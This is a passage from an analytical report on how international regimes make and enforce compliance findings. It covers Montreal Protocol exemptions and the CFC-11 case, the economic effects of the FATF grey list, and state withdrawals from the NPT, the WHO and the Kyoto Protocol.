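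The sociologist Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the American government used the exemptions to protect its strawberry growers from competition. The wording of the criteria made this easy, because a government could describe almost any loss of income as a market disruption and almost any costlier method as economically unfeasible. The government defended the exemptions by arguing that some alternatives worked less well in particular soils and climates, and the reviewers accepted much of this argument.

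The exemptions did shrink, and by 2016 the American one was below 1% of the 1991 level. The parties kept the largest user inside the system by allowing it about a decade of extra use. They never limited the use of methyl bromide to treat traded goods, such as grain and timber, against pests. A government that cannot stop a limit from passing can still fight over its exceptions, and those negotiations attract much less attention.

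### Mild findings and one trade ban

A non-compliance case can begin when a party admits that it is failing to comply, another party raises a concern about it, or the Secretariat spots a problem in the annual data that all parties must report. The Implementation Committee examines the case and recommends a response, and the Meeting of the Parties decides. The Meeting can offer help (measure A), issue a caution (measure B) or suspend some of the party's rights under the treaty, including trade in the chemical concerned (measure C).

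The parties to the Montreal Protocol routinely name countries as non-compliant. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) records a finding of non-compliance against Iceland merely for submitting its data late. Mali had reported HFC consumption more than four times its limit. The parties asked it to submit either a plan for returning to compliance or evidence that its baseline was wrong, and said that it would keep its good standing and its funding if it did so. "Non-compliance" is a much less damaging term under the Protocol than at the IAEA, which makes it easier to apply to small breaches.

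In November 2025 the parties suspended trade for the first time, barring all HCFC trade between North Korea and other parties until North Korea returns to compliance. North Korea had promised to produce no HCFCs in 2023 and to consume no more than 33.2 tonnes, weighted by ozone damage. It reported producing 24.77 tonnes and consuming 57.76, and ignored repeated requests for an explanation. The parties had cautioned it in three earlier decisions, starting in 2020.

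The North Korean case shows that the parties will eventually punish a country that does not cooperate, although North Korea was easy to punish because it has few allies. The procedure also relies heavily on honest reporting. North Korea's own figures proved its noncompliance, and a government that falsely reported zero would have looked compliant.

### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Protocol has banned nearly all production worldwide since 2010, but old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions were 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, above the 2002–2012 average, an increase of about 25%. The margin is wide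 partly because changes in air circulation could have affected the measurements. The evidence pointed to eastern Asia, but measurements from remote stations were not enough to identify a country.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11 in foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, to estimate that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest could have come from other countries or from parts of China that the stations could not observe. Leaks from old foam were unlikely to explain so large an increase,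 so new production was probably the cause.

Global emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. Two papers published in 2021 reported these falls. One, by Sunyoung Park and colleagues, also found that emissions of two related chemicals had started to fall one to two years earlier. Illegal production may therefore have begun to decline before the 2018 paper appeared, so publicity probably does not explain the whole decline.

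The parties made no formal finding against China. In their 2018 and 2019 decisions, they requested more information and told all parties to enforce the ban. China inspected foam makers and prosecuted some illegal producers, but the quantities it reported finding were far too small to explain the emissions.

The Protocol obliges each party to ensure that its production stays within the limit, so it would be a weak defence for China to say that criminals made the gas without its knowledge. A more reasonable defence is that the atmospheric estimates traced emissions to a region and a period, while a finding would normally rest on a party's production in a particular year. Even so, the parties had much better evidence of a serious breach by China than they needed to name Mali. The most likely explanation is China's importance to the treaty, combined with a procedure built around self-reported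 data. The quiet approach may have worked better than an accusation, since emissions returned to normal within about a year of the first paper.

A similar problem with HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, is still unsolved. In 2025 the panels told the parties that atmospheric measurements implied 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes more of it than reports and estimates from industry could explain. One delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail about the discrepancy in "Eastern China that began around 2015". After what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin called an intense discussion, the parties removed the reference to a region and invited "relevant parties" to examine their own emissions. The discrepancy was still a concern when the parties met in Kigali a year later, according to KT Press.

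Scientists could trace the CFC-11 emissions only because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind of the source. Many other regions have no such station. In 2025 the parties set aside $100,000 to continue evaluating possible sites for new stations, and the countries concerned can decline to take part.

### Why limits kept getting tighter

The Protocol is a success by almost any measure. KT Press reports that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out worldwide. It is less clear how much the adjustment procedure contributed. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the first cuts in CFCs, up to 1989, were about what countries would have made voluntarily. Their argument is fairly convincing for those years, but it cannot explain the full phase-outs that followed or the cuts by developing countries.

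Industry support made agreement easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits from 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It expected to sell the substitutes, but the ones industry preferred were HCFCs and HFCs, and the parties later had to restrict both. The United States also had an unusually strong interest in acting. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer, mostly from fewer skin cancers, were more than 100 times the costs.

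To draw in countries with less to gain, the treaty added trade restrictions and financial help. Parties may not trade controlled substances with states outside the treaty, a restriction the economist Scott Barrett considers essential because it kept countries from profiting by staying out. The financial help came from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had insisted on such help. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but the trade restrictions also gave them a reason to join, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

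Methyl bromide is a useful comparison with CFCs because the same adjustment procedure, panels and trade rules applied to both. Methyl bromide users had poorer substitutes than CFC users, and American growers lobbied against the deadline instead of preparing to profit from it. The parties still set an early date, but then granted exceptions to it for more than a decade.

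## Making a finding costly through the FATF grey list

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can suspend a country's trade in a chemical, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no such power over the countries on its grey list. It publishes their names and weaknesses, and banks and investors decide whether to treat those countries differently. One estimate puts the fall in foreign money after listing at 7.6% of quarterly GDP, while other studies find no effect.

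### From an evaluation to the list

The FATF has 40 members, and regional bodies apply its standards to almost every other country. The standards are 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In a "mutual evaluation", assessors grade a country on each recommendation and on 11 outcomes, which measure whether its rules work in practice.

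An evaluation takes about a year. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes a team of about five experts who spend roughly ten working days in the country. The FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting at least 27 weeks later. The plenary has the final say on the report's wording, so governments control both the findings and the decision that follows. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, votes on a report that it cannot rewrite.

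A poor evaluation can lead to a review. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, any one of these results is enough:

- poor grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations
- poor grades on at least three of six core recommendations, which cover matters such as customer checks and the crime of terrorist financing
- low or moderate grades on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two low ones
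- low grades on at least six outcomes

A country can also come under review if it stays out of its regional body or delays publication of its evaluation. An FATF member or a regional body can nominate a country for review because of a specific risk, regardless of its grades.

After a poor evaluation, a country has a year under observation to fix its problems. A regional group within the FATF's International Co-operation Review Group then judges the country's progress and offers its officials a face-to-face meeting. If progress is too slow, the group drafts an action plan in consultation with the government. The country joins the grey list once its leaders commit to completing the plan on time (FATF, 2025). The plenary decides by consensus and announces changes to the list in February, June and October. As with notification under the International Health Regulations, a review starts when numerical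 criteria are met, but its outcome depends on judgement.

The FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to its grey list in February 2026, and Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in June. All four had been on the list before and left it between 2015 and 2018. Either their earlier reforms did not last or the standards became harder to meet, since the FATF now puts more weight on results than on the text of laws.

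### What the two lists ask for

In *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), FATF calls on grey-listed countries to complete their action plans quickly. It does not call for sanctions against them or for extra checks on all customers from those countries.

For countries on the black list, the FATF does tell its members to apply enhanced due diligence, which means asking more about who a customer is and where the money comes from. In the most serious cases it also calls for counter-measures, such as limits on business with the country. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on the black list in October 2026. The FATF added Myanmar in October 2022 after the country missed a deadline to fix its problems, and asked for enhanced due diligence but not counter-measures.

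### How a listing becomes a cost

A bank in Papua New Guinea that wants to send dollars abroad usually needs an account at a larger foreign bank, known as its correspondent. If the correspondent passes on criminal money, its own regulator may fine it. Many large banks therefore keep automated ratings of country risk. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that banks typically change these ratings only when the FATF publishes its list. The correspondent may then require more documents for payments, or it may close the account, a practice known as de-risking.

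Suppose, to use invented figures, that the correspondent earns $200,000 a year from the account and spends $150,000 checking its payments. If a listing adds $100,000 of checks, the account loses $50,000 a year and the correspondent has good reason to close it. The same extra cost would hardly matter if the account brought in $5 million a year. A small economy could therefore lose banking services even if little criminal money passes through it.

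In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse calls this process market enforcement. She expects it to work when investors trust the organisation's assessments and the countries concerned compete for capital.

Regulators add to the consequences of a grey listing. Investec's *A break in the clouds as South Africa exits greylist* says that a grey listing automatically puts a country on the European Union's and Britain's own high-risk lists, which require stricter checks. "Automatically" is too strong for the EU, whose list covers only countries outside the Union. Bulgaria and Croatia, both EU members, therefore stayed off the EU list when the FATF grey-listed them in 2023.

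Some of the harm from grey-listing comes from the action plan a country must complete to leave the list. *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, a 2026 paper from the Royal United Services Institute in London that uses Nigeria as its main case, argues that the pressure to complete the plan raises banks' costs and can lead them to drop customers. People with little money may then find it harder to get an account. The paper notes that nobody has consistent figures on the size of this effect.

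### Estimates of the loss

The 7.6% figure comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). Kida and Paetzold tracked capital flows from 2000 to 2017, and their main estimate covers 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. Because many other things affect capital flows, they started with 2,842 candidate control variables based on interest rates, exchange rates, credit ratings and similar data. They used a statistical procedure called lasso to select the variables that best predicted either capital inflows or grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression to estimate the effect of a listing with those variables held constant.

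Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of a listing, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter. This is a severe drop, since only about one in four developing economies in the data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

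The estimate also depends on which quarters count as the time of listing. Kida and Paetzold's main result counts three quarters on either side of the announcement. The fall is 4.8% when they count one quarter on either side and 8.2% when they count four. Only about 0.7% of their observations are listings, but the result was similar when they rebalanced the data.

Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries between 2000 and 2024, including 45 that the FATF had grey-listed, and found a much smaller effect. Using machine learning to choose and combine the control variables, they estimated that capital inflows fell by 2.3% of quarterly GDP and banking inflows by 1.8%. For the country with $100 billion of annual output, capital inflows would fall by about $575 million a quarter. They put the total cost of being on the list at roughly 1% of annual GDP.

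They also compared each country's flows just before and just after the FATF published its listing. Capital inflows dropped by 1.4% of quarterly GDP and banking inflows by 1.25%. As a check, they randomly moved the listing dates to other FATF meetings 500 times, and the false dates produced effects close to zero. This is good evidence that inflows fell when the FATF named these countries, although other bad news about a country could have come out in the same quarter.

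Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramaki (2016) counted international payments between 2004 and 2014. Listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change consistently. Robert Kudrle (2009) found little systematic effect on banking in 38 tax havens. *The FATF Greylisting Effect On Banking Sector Performance* covers 98 grey-listed countries from 2000 to 2025 and reports significant effects on four of 14 banking and economic measures. Chance alone might produce about one significant result at the standard 5% level, so it is a less likely explanation for four.

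### The case that listing does nothing

Morse estimated that a listing reduced international banks' lending to a country by about 15%, but missing data left only ten listed countries in her calculation. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) challenged the market explanation in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*. Their later analysis included all 47 countries listed in the period and 88 that had never been listed. The estimated fall shrank to between 2% and 3% and was no longer statistically significant.

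They then used a newer method designed for cases in which countries join a list at different times, and found no significant effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. But the margin of error for bank lending ran from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which is too wide to rule out Morse's 15%. Their simpler calculation was precise enough to rule it out, but it used the kind of method they had criticised in her work. They showed that her evidence was fragile, but not that listing has no effect.

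Their interviews with people who help banks check customers more seriously challenge the idea that a listing automatically changes how banks behave. Banks screen customers against dozens or hundreds of lists, and they can buy detailed profiles of individual companies. A standard questionnaire written by a group of 13 global banks contains 107 questions, none of them about the FATF's lists. However, a bank that ignores the FATF could still respond to it indirectly, because the EU's list largely follows the FATF's.

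Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that governments reform because they believe a listing will hurt them, and that this belief has survived without good evidence. If that is right, the grey list can change laws without imposing much of a penalty, but it would become less effective if finance ministers stopped believing in the harm.

### Why the estimates differ

The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things. A country could receive 10% fewer payments but the same amount of money if only small payments stopped. Money may also move to informal transfer services or cryptocurrency, which official statistics often miss. Kida and Paetzold found signs of some diversion, but too little to explain the whole fall.

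Investors can also react before a country is listed, because the FATF discusses the country's evaluation long before then. Suppose a country normally receives inflows of $2 billion a quarter, which fall to $1.7 billion after investors read the evaluation and to $1.6 billion after the listing. Comparing the quarters just before and after the listing gives a loss of $100 million. Comparing the quarter after the listing with a normal quarter gives $400 million, but some of that may be a reaction to the country's weaknesses and not to the FATF.

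Kida and Paetzold found that capital was already leaving a few quarters before the announcement. In Lagarda and Verastegui's data, capital inflows fell by 1.6% of quarterly GDP at the first public announcement and by 1.4% at the formal listing. So some investors moved early, but the formal listing still seems to have had an effect.

Countries' existing problems push estimates in the opposite direction. The FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and some of them are also at war or in an economic crisis. Investors had many reasons to leave Myanmar after its 2021 coup. Researchers can control for credit ratings and growth forecasts, but not for everything investors know. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, warns that a correlation between listings and financial flows does not necessarily mean that one caused the other.

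The smaller recent estimate is more credible than the 7.6% figure because it draws on more listings, more years and several methods. It still comes from a working paper, and its banking data are proprietary and cover only 2010 to 2017. For an emerging economy open to foreign money, a loss of around 1% of annual GDP is a reasonable guess, but there is a good chance that the true figure is close to zero for some countries and several times higher for others. None of these estimates includes what countries spend on reforms to stay off the list, so they probably understate how much pressure the FATF exerts.

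### Rich countries and poor ones

No G7 country has been on the grey list, although the G7 countries host many of the banks and companies that launder the most money. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on disclosing who really owns a company. It also received poor grades on two of the six core recommendations, and a third poor grade would have triggered a review. The criteria mostly count weaknesses instead of measuring how much criminal money each one lets through, so they favor a country with a few large gaps over a poor country with many small ones.

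In October 2024 the FATF changed which countries it reviews first. *Greylisted what it really costs and what it takes to be removed*, by the screening software company Silent Eight, reports that the FATF now gives priority to high-income countries and to financial centres with assets above $10 billion. The threshold was previously $5 billion. Countries with little capacity are generally exempt unless they pose a higher risk.

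The FATF listed Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco before October 2024, although Silent Eight suggests that their listings show the change taking effect. The four countries added in 2026 are better examples, since none is among the UN's least developed countries and Kuwait is rich. It is still too early to judge the change's effect, because the FATF's new round of evaluations began only in late 2025, and a country that does badly in it has a year under observation before the FATF can list it.

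*Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) objects to the common assumption that the listing process is infallible and notes that few scholars have studied its politics. Zerden (2022), reviewing Morse's book on the subject, points out that the FATF has grey-listed at least eighteen US allies. This does not fit well with the simplest political charge, that the United States uses the list against its opponents.

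### Pakistan, Russia and Myanmar

The FATF grey-listed Pakistan in June 2018, after the United States and several European governments nominated it over terrorist financing. Pakistan blamed political pressure, especially from India. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list, and Pakistan called this proof of its claim. Marcus Pleyer, the FATF's president at the time, replied that its members decide by consensus and that no single country can determine the result.

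Pakistan's evaluation, published in 2019, supports the FATF's decision to list the country. Pakistan received poor grades on 30 of the 40 recommendations and low grades on ten of the 11 outcomes, far more than the listing criteria require. But the FATF had listed it more than a year earlier through a nomination, which depends much more on judgement than those criteria do. Politics may also have affected how long Pakistan stayed on the list. By June 2021 it had completed 26 of the 27 items in its original plan, but the FATF kept it on the list for another 16 months, partly so that it would complete a second plan based on the 2019 evaluation.

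In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership because its actions ran counter to the organisation's principles. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to put Russia on the black list, citing its dealings with Iran and North Korea, but members have not agreed. One defence of the FATF is that Russia did fairly well in its 2019 evaluation and that the lists are not a punishment for war. This defence is incomplete, because members can also nominate a country over a specific risk, as they did with Pakistan. Russia also has partners in the FATF, including China and India, who can protect it because decisions require consensus.

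On 30 October 2026 Reuters reported that Japan was pushing for Myanmar's removal from the black list, citing a senior Japanese official and another person familiar with the matter. According to *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026), the version published by bdnews24, the official said Japan wanted this because it has many companies in Myanmar and believed that removal would make business easier and help the economy recover. The second person said that at least one other major Asian country supported the effort.

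Japan's finance ministry denied the report, telling Reuters that Japan had not sought Myanmar's removal and wanted the country to improve its controls, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *日本财政部否认推动将缅甸移出反洗钱黑名单* (2026). Reuters went back to one of its two sources, who stood by the account. A spokesman for Myanmar's government claimed that the United States, China, Japan, India, South Korea and Indonesia had all recognised its progress. Myanmar seems to have stayed on the list, since the spokesman was still describing its efforts to be removed when he spoke the day after the FATF's meeting ended.

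If the report is accurate, Japan asked the FATF to consider business interests, which are not among its criteria. In June the FATF had found some progress in Myanmar but said the country urgently needed to investigate and prosecute more money laundering. When Reuters asked about the lobbying, the FATF's secretariat said only that discussions were confidential and that it would announce any changes after the meeting. Confidentiality may help members speak frankly about one another, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether members applied the criteria. Because the FATF decides by consensus, it is hard for one government to get a country listed or removed on its own, but a few governments can easily block either decision.

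### Who can be hurt by a market penalty

A listing costs more when a country relies on money from abroad. Lagarda and Verastegui divided the countries they studied into groups and estimated the fall in inflows for each group as a percentage of quarterly GDP.

| Group | Banking inflows | Capital inflows |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging and developing economies | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| Advanced economies | −0.9 | −1.2 |
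| More open to trade | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Less open to trade | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| More open to capital | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Less open to capital | −1.4 | −1.9 |

The difference between emerging and advanced economies is large. The differences by openness are smaller, so they support the theory only modestly.

The countries added in 2026 depend on foreign finance in different ways. Kuwait invests far more abroad than it needs to borrow, so a fall in inflows should hurt it less, although its banks still need dollar accounts. Foreign groups, mostly from the EU, own much of Bosnia and Herzegovina's banking sector and can decide from their headquarters how much risk to accept there. Iraq receives its oil revenue through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so the US government could already pressure it without the FATF. North Korea, which is on the black list, has so little legal business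 with foreign banks that a further warning can hardly reduce it.

Exposure works only if banks and investors have a reason to react. They must expect to lose money by ignoring the warning, whether through fines, bad loans or damage to their reputation, and they must learn something new from it. When South Africa left the grey list in October 2025, the rand and government bond yields barely moved, which Investec took as a sign that investors had already priced in the decision.

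Unlike a court, which can impose a smaller fine for a smaller offence, the FATF also cannot set the size of the penalty. Banks close accounts when they stop being profitable, so a country with modest weaknesses and few profitable customers may lose more than one with serious weaknesses and a large market.

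## Preparing for withdrawal and refusal to cooperate

The FATF can list a country that never joined it, but the IAEA, the WHO and the Montreal Protocol depend on states choosing to stay. A state that resents a declaration, or expects one, can leave the treaty, stay in but stop cooperating, reject new rules, or withhold money. North Korea says it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, while Iran has remained a party and kept inspectors out of most of its sites. Since January 2025 the United States has given the WHO notice of withdrawal, rejected its new rules and stopped paying dues.

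### Exit clauses and treaties without them

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for withdrawal. Article 54 lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties that have no exit clause. A state may leave one only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least 12 months' notice.

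*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that the word "nature" is vague because the lawyers who drafted the text disagreed. In 1963 one of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed that states should be free to leave the founding treaty of an international organisation but not a disarmament treaty. His lists of treaty types divided the drafters, who compromised by naming no types in the text.

In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General considered that withdrawal required the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. North Korea seems to have accepted this, since it submitted a long-overdue report under the treaty in 2000. The lack of an exit clause can therefore keep a state formally in a treaty without making the state respect it.

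| Treaty | When a state may leave | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | When it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests | 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Once it has been under the first CFC limits for four years | 1 year |
| Kyoto Protocol | Three years after the treaty takes effect for it | 1 year |
| WHO Constitution | No clause; the United States reserved a right to leave in 1948 | 1 year for the United States, which must also pay that year's dues |

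A state withdrawing from the NPT must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council, and describe the extraordinary events that led to its decision. But it judges for itself whether those events justify leaving, and the withdrawal clause gives the other parties no vote, even if they find its explanation absurd.

Under the Montreal Protocol, withdrawal is the only way to escape an adjustment. A party that gave notice on the day the UN announced a new limit would still be bound by it for about six months, and would then face the trade restrictions on states outside the treaty. The International Health Regulations (IHR) are less strict, since a government can reject an amendment and keep the older rules.

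### North Korea, 1993–2006

In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked for a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared. Inspectors suspected that the sites held nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea called them military sites and refused. The Board of Governors backed Blix's request on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It blamed American military exercises with South Korea and accused the IAEA of bias.

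North Korea gave notice of withdrawal almost three weeks before the Board found it in non-compliance, so the finding can't have caused the withdrawal notice, though North Korea may well have seen the finding coming.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with American officials in New York. The notice period had given the negotiators a deadline. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production, and the freeze lasted about eight years. This episode is the best evidence that even a short notice period can be useful, although North Korea may have given notice mainly to get a deal.

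The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The United States and its partners stopped supplying fuel oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 6 January 2003 the Board demanded their return. Four days later North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), which surveys how states have left earlier treaties, North Korea cited both the Board's resolution and American hostility.

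North Korea's argument that it needed to give only one more day's notice in 2003 is weak. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but does not mention pausing one for ten years. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give a new three months' notice and could not leave before April 2003. Some governments also object that it never properly explained the extraordinary events behind its withdrawal, or that a state already in breach cannot use the exit clause. The parties to the NPT have never ruled on any of these questions, and the chairs of their conferences have kept North Korea's nameplate out of sight to avoid a decision on its status. The United States still treats North Korea as violating the treaty.

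North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Even a fresh notice of withdrawal would have expired three and a half years earlier, so whether the test broke the treaty depends on the objections to the notice itself, not on the dispute over the missing three months. After the test, the Security Council avoided this question by imposing its own binding ban on North Korean nuclear tests and demanding that North Korea retract its withdrawal. The Board had reported the case to the Council in February 2003, but the Council did not urge North Korea to return to the NPT until July 2006, less than three months before the test. This delay probably did more harm than the wording of the exit clause.

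### How Iran stopped cooperating without leaving

On 25 June 2025, the day after the fighting with Israel stopped, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the law took effect on 2 July. It bars inspections unless Iran's Supreme National Security Council approves them, which lets the government admit inspectors to one site and refuse them at another. It also makes renewed cooperation depend on the safety of nuclear sites and scientists. The law did not change Iran's international obligations, because under the Vienna Convention a state cannot use its own laws to justify breaking a treaty.

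The law followed both the Board's non-compliance finding and the bombing, so it is hard to say which prompted it. Its conditions mainly concern the safety of the sites, which suggests that the bombing mattered more.

Some members of parliament want to go further. On 28 March 2026, during the second war, one of them announced a bill to leave the NPT, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal, and endorse a new agreement on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) notes that parliament had not met since the strikes began. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman, Ebrahim Rezaei, who said that the treaty had not protected Iran from attack. He also asked why the West should object when the United States had left more than 60 international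 organisations and conventions.

Members submitted another bill on 20 September, 11 days after the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, and marked it for the fastest possible treatment. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reported that it still needed approval from the speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, before parliament could debate it. The bill's sponsor argued that treaty membership brought Iran "nothing but losses". The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said at about the same time that Iran still did not want nuclear weapons but might leave the treaty in response to American and Israeli threats.

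Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian MPs were still debating an exit from the NPT in mid-November. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would urgently pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave (Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026)). He stressed that those leaders, not parliament, would make the decision. Iran does not appear to have given notice of withdrawal by early December 2026.

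A bill marked as extremely urgent that has not advanced in two months looks more like a bargaining tool than a plan. Iran also has good reasons to stay in the treaty. As a party, it can still claim a right to peaceful nuclear technology and complain that others bombed facilities under safeguards. Withdrawal would take effect three months after Iran gave notice, and Israel or the United States might treat the notice as evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. By staying in and refusing access, Iran avoids that risk but still denies the IAEA most of the information it would lose if Iran left.

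### The United States, Argentina and the WHO

President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had also given notice in July 2020, but his successor cancelled it before it took effect. In his 2025 order, Trump accused the WHO of mishandling Covid-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from member states, and complained that the United States paid far more than China.

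The Covid-19 complaint concerns an emergency declaration that was not made against the United States. Declaring the emergency a week earlier would have weakened this complaint but not changed what the United States paid. The American government has since announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, including those for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. None of those declares health emergencies, so the departure from the WHO looks mainly like part of a broader policy.

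In July 2025 the United States also rejected the IHR amendments that created the "pandemic emergency". Its officials argued that the amendments would give the WHO too much influence over American health policy. This complaint about what future declarations might do was exaggerated, because the recommendations that come with a declaration are not binding. The rejection was lawful and unrelated to the dispute over membership.

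It is unclear whether the United States has left the WHO. Its notice period ended in January 2026, but it had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, about $260 million in total. In 1948 it had made payment for the fiscal year one of its conditions for withdrawing. CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) reported in May that the WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal and that diplomats broadly preferred to leave the matter vague. Helfer holds that an exit has no effect unless it meets the agreed conditions, and that a state that stops performing its obligations anyway remains a party in breach. On that view, the United States is still a member and still owes its dues.

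In 2025 Argentina followed the United States in moving to leave the WHO, citing its handling of the pandemic and a lack of independence. Argentina's legal position is weaker in one respect, because only the United States had reserved a right to leave. Argentina has to argue that the WHO's founding treaty implies such a right, as Waldock thought the founding treaties of organisations did. The WHO has not confirmed Argentina's departure either.

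There is a precedent for leaving a state's membership status vague. When the Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the WHO around 1950, the organisation treated them as absent members. They accepted this description when they came back some years later, and paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. A vague status makes it easier for a state to return, but other governments also learn that they can ignore the conditions.

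Withholding money does more damage than the legal argument. Switzerland's health minister said in May 2026 that the WHO's budget had fallen by about 21%, or nearly $1 billion, and that the organization had cut hundreds of jobs. Tedros still declared the Ebola emergency that month within two days of laboratory confirmation, since a declaration costs very little compared with finding outbreaks and treating patients. A government can therefore reduce what a body's declarations achieve by withholding money, without changing the body's legal powers.

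### Canada leaves before the count

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, Canada promised to cut its average greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012 to 6% below their 1990 level. In 2010 they were about 17% above that level. Canada could have bought emission credits to cover the gap, which its environment minister, Peter Kent, said would cost about C$14 billion. If Canada had done nothing, the treaty's compliance committee would very probably have found it in breach. The penalty was to make up the shortfall, plus another 30% of it, in the next period.

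Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period ended and long before anyone could have completed the official count of emissions. Canada was likely to miss its target, which explains the timing much better than the reason given by Peter Kent, the environment minister. Kent argued that the treaty could not work because it set no limits for China or for the United States, which had never ratified it. This was a fair criticism, but it had been just as true when Canada ratified the treaty in 2002.

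Canada complied with the Kyoto Protocol's withdrawal clause when it left. The protocol set emissions targets for a five-year period but let parties withdraw with one year's notice, so any party could track its emissions for almost four years before deciding whether to stay and have its compliance assessed.

### How often states leave, and why

Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals among 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. States had left 191 of the agreements (3.5%), which averaged about eight withdrawals each. The withdrawal rate held roughly steady or fell slightly over 50 years.

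*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 534 organisations. About 90% of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal, and about half of the states that left later returned. States were most likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from other members' or if they were losing power relative to others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that most withdrawals are attempts to bargain for changes in the organisation. They found no consistent link with populism or nationalism.

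They also found that states were no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement. This is some evidence that a declaration can have consequences without driving members out, but it is limited because states that fear enforcement may never join such an organisation, and most organisations never make a finding that threatens a member's security. The count also leaves out governments that stay in but stop cooperating, as Iran did. The 90% figure is also a poor guide to Iran, because Iran threatened to withdraw just after its nuclear sites were bombed, and few other governments made their threats in similar circumstances.

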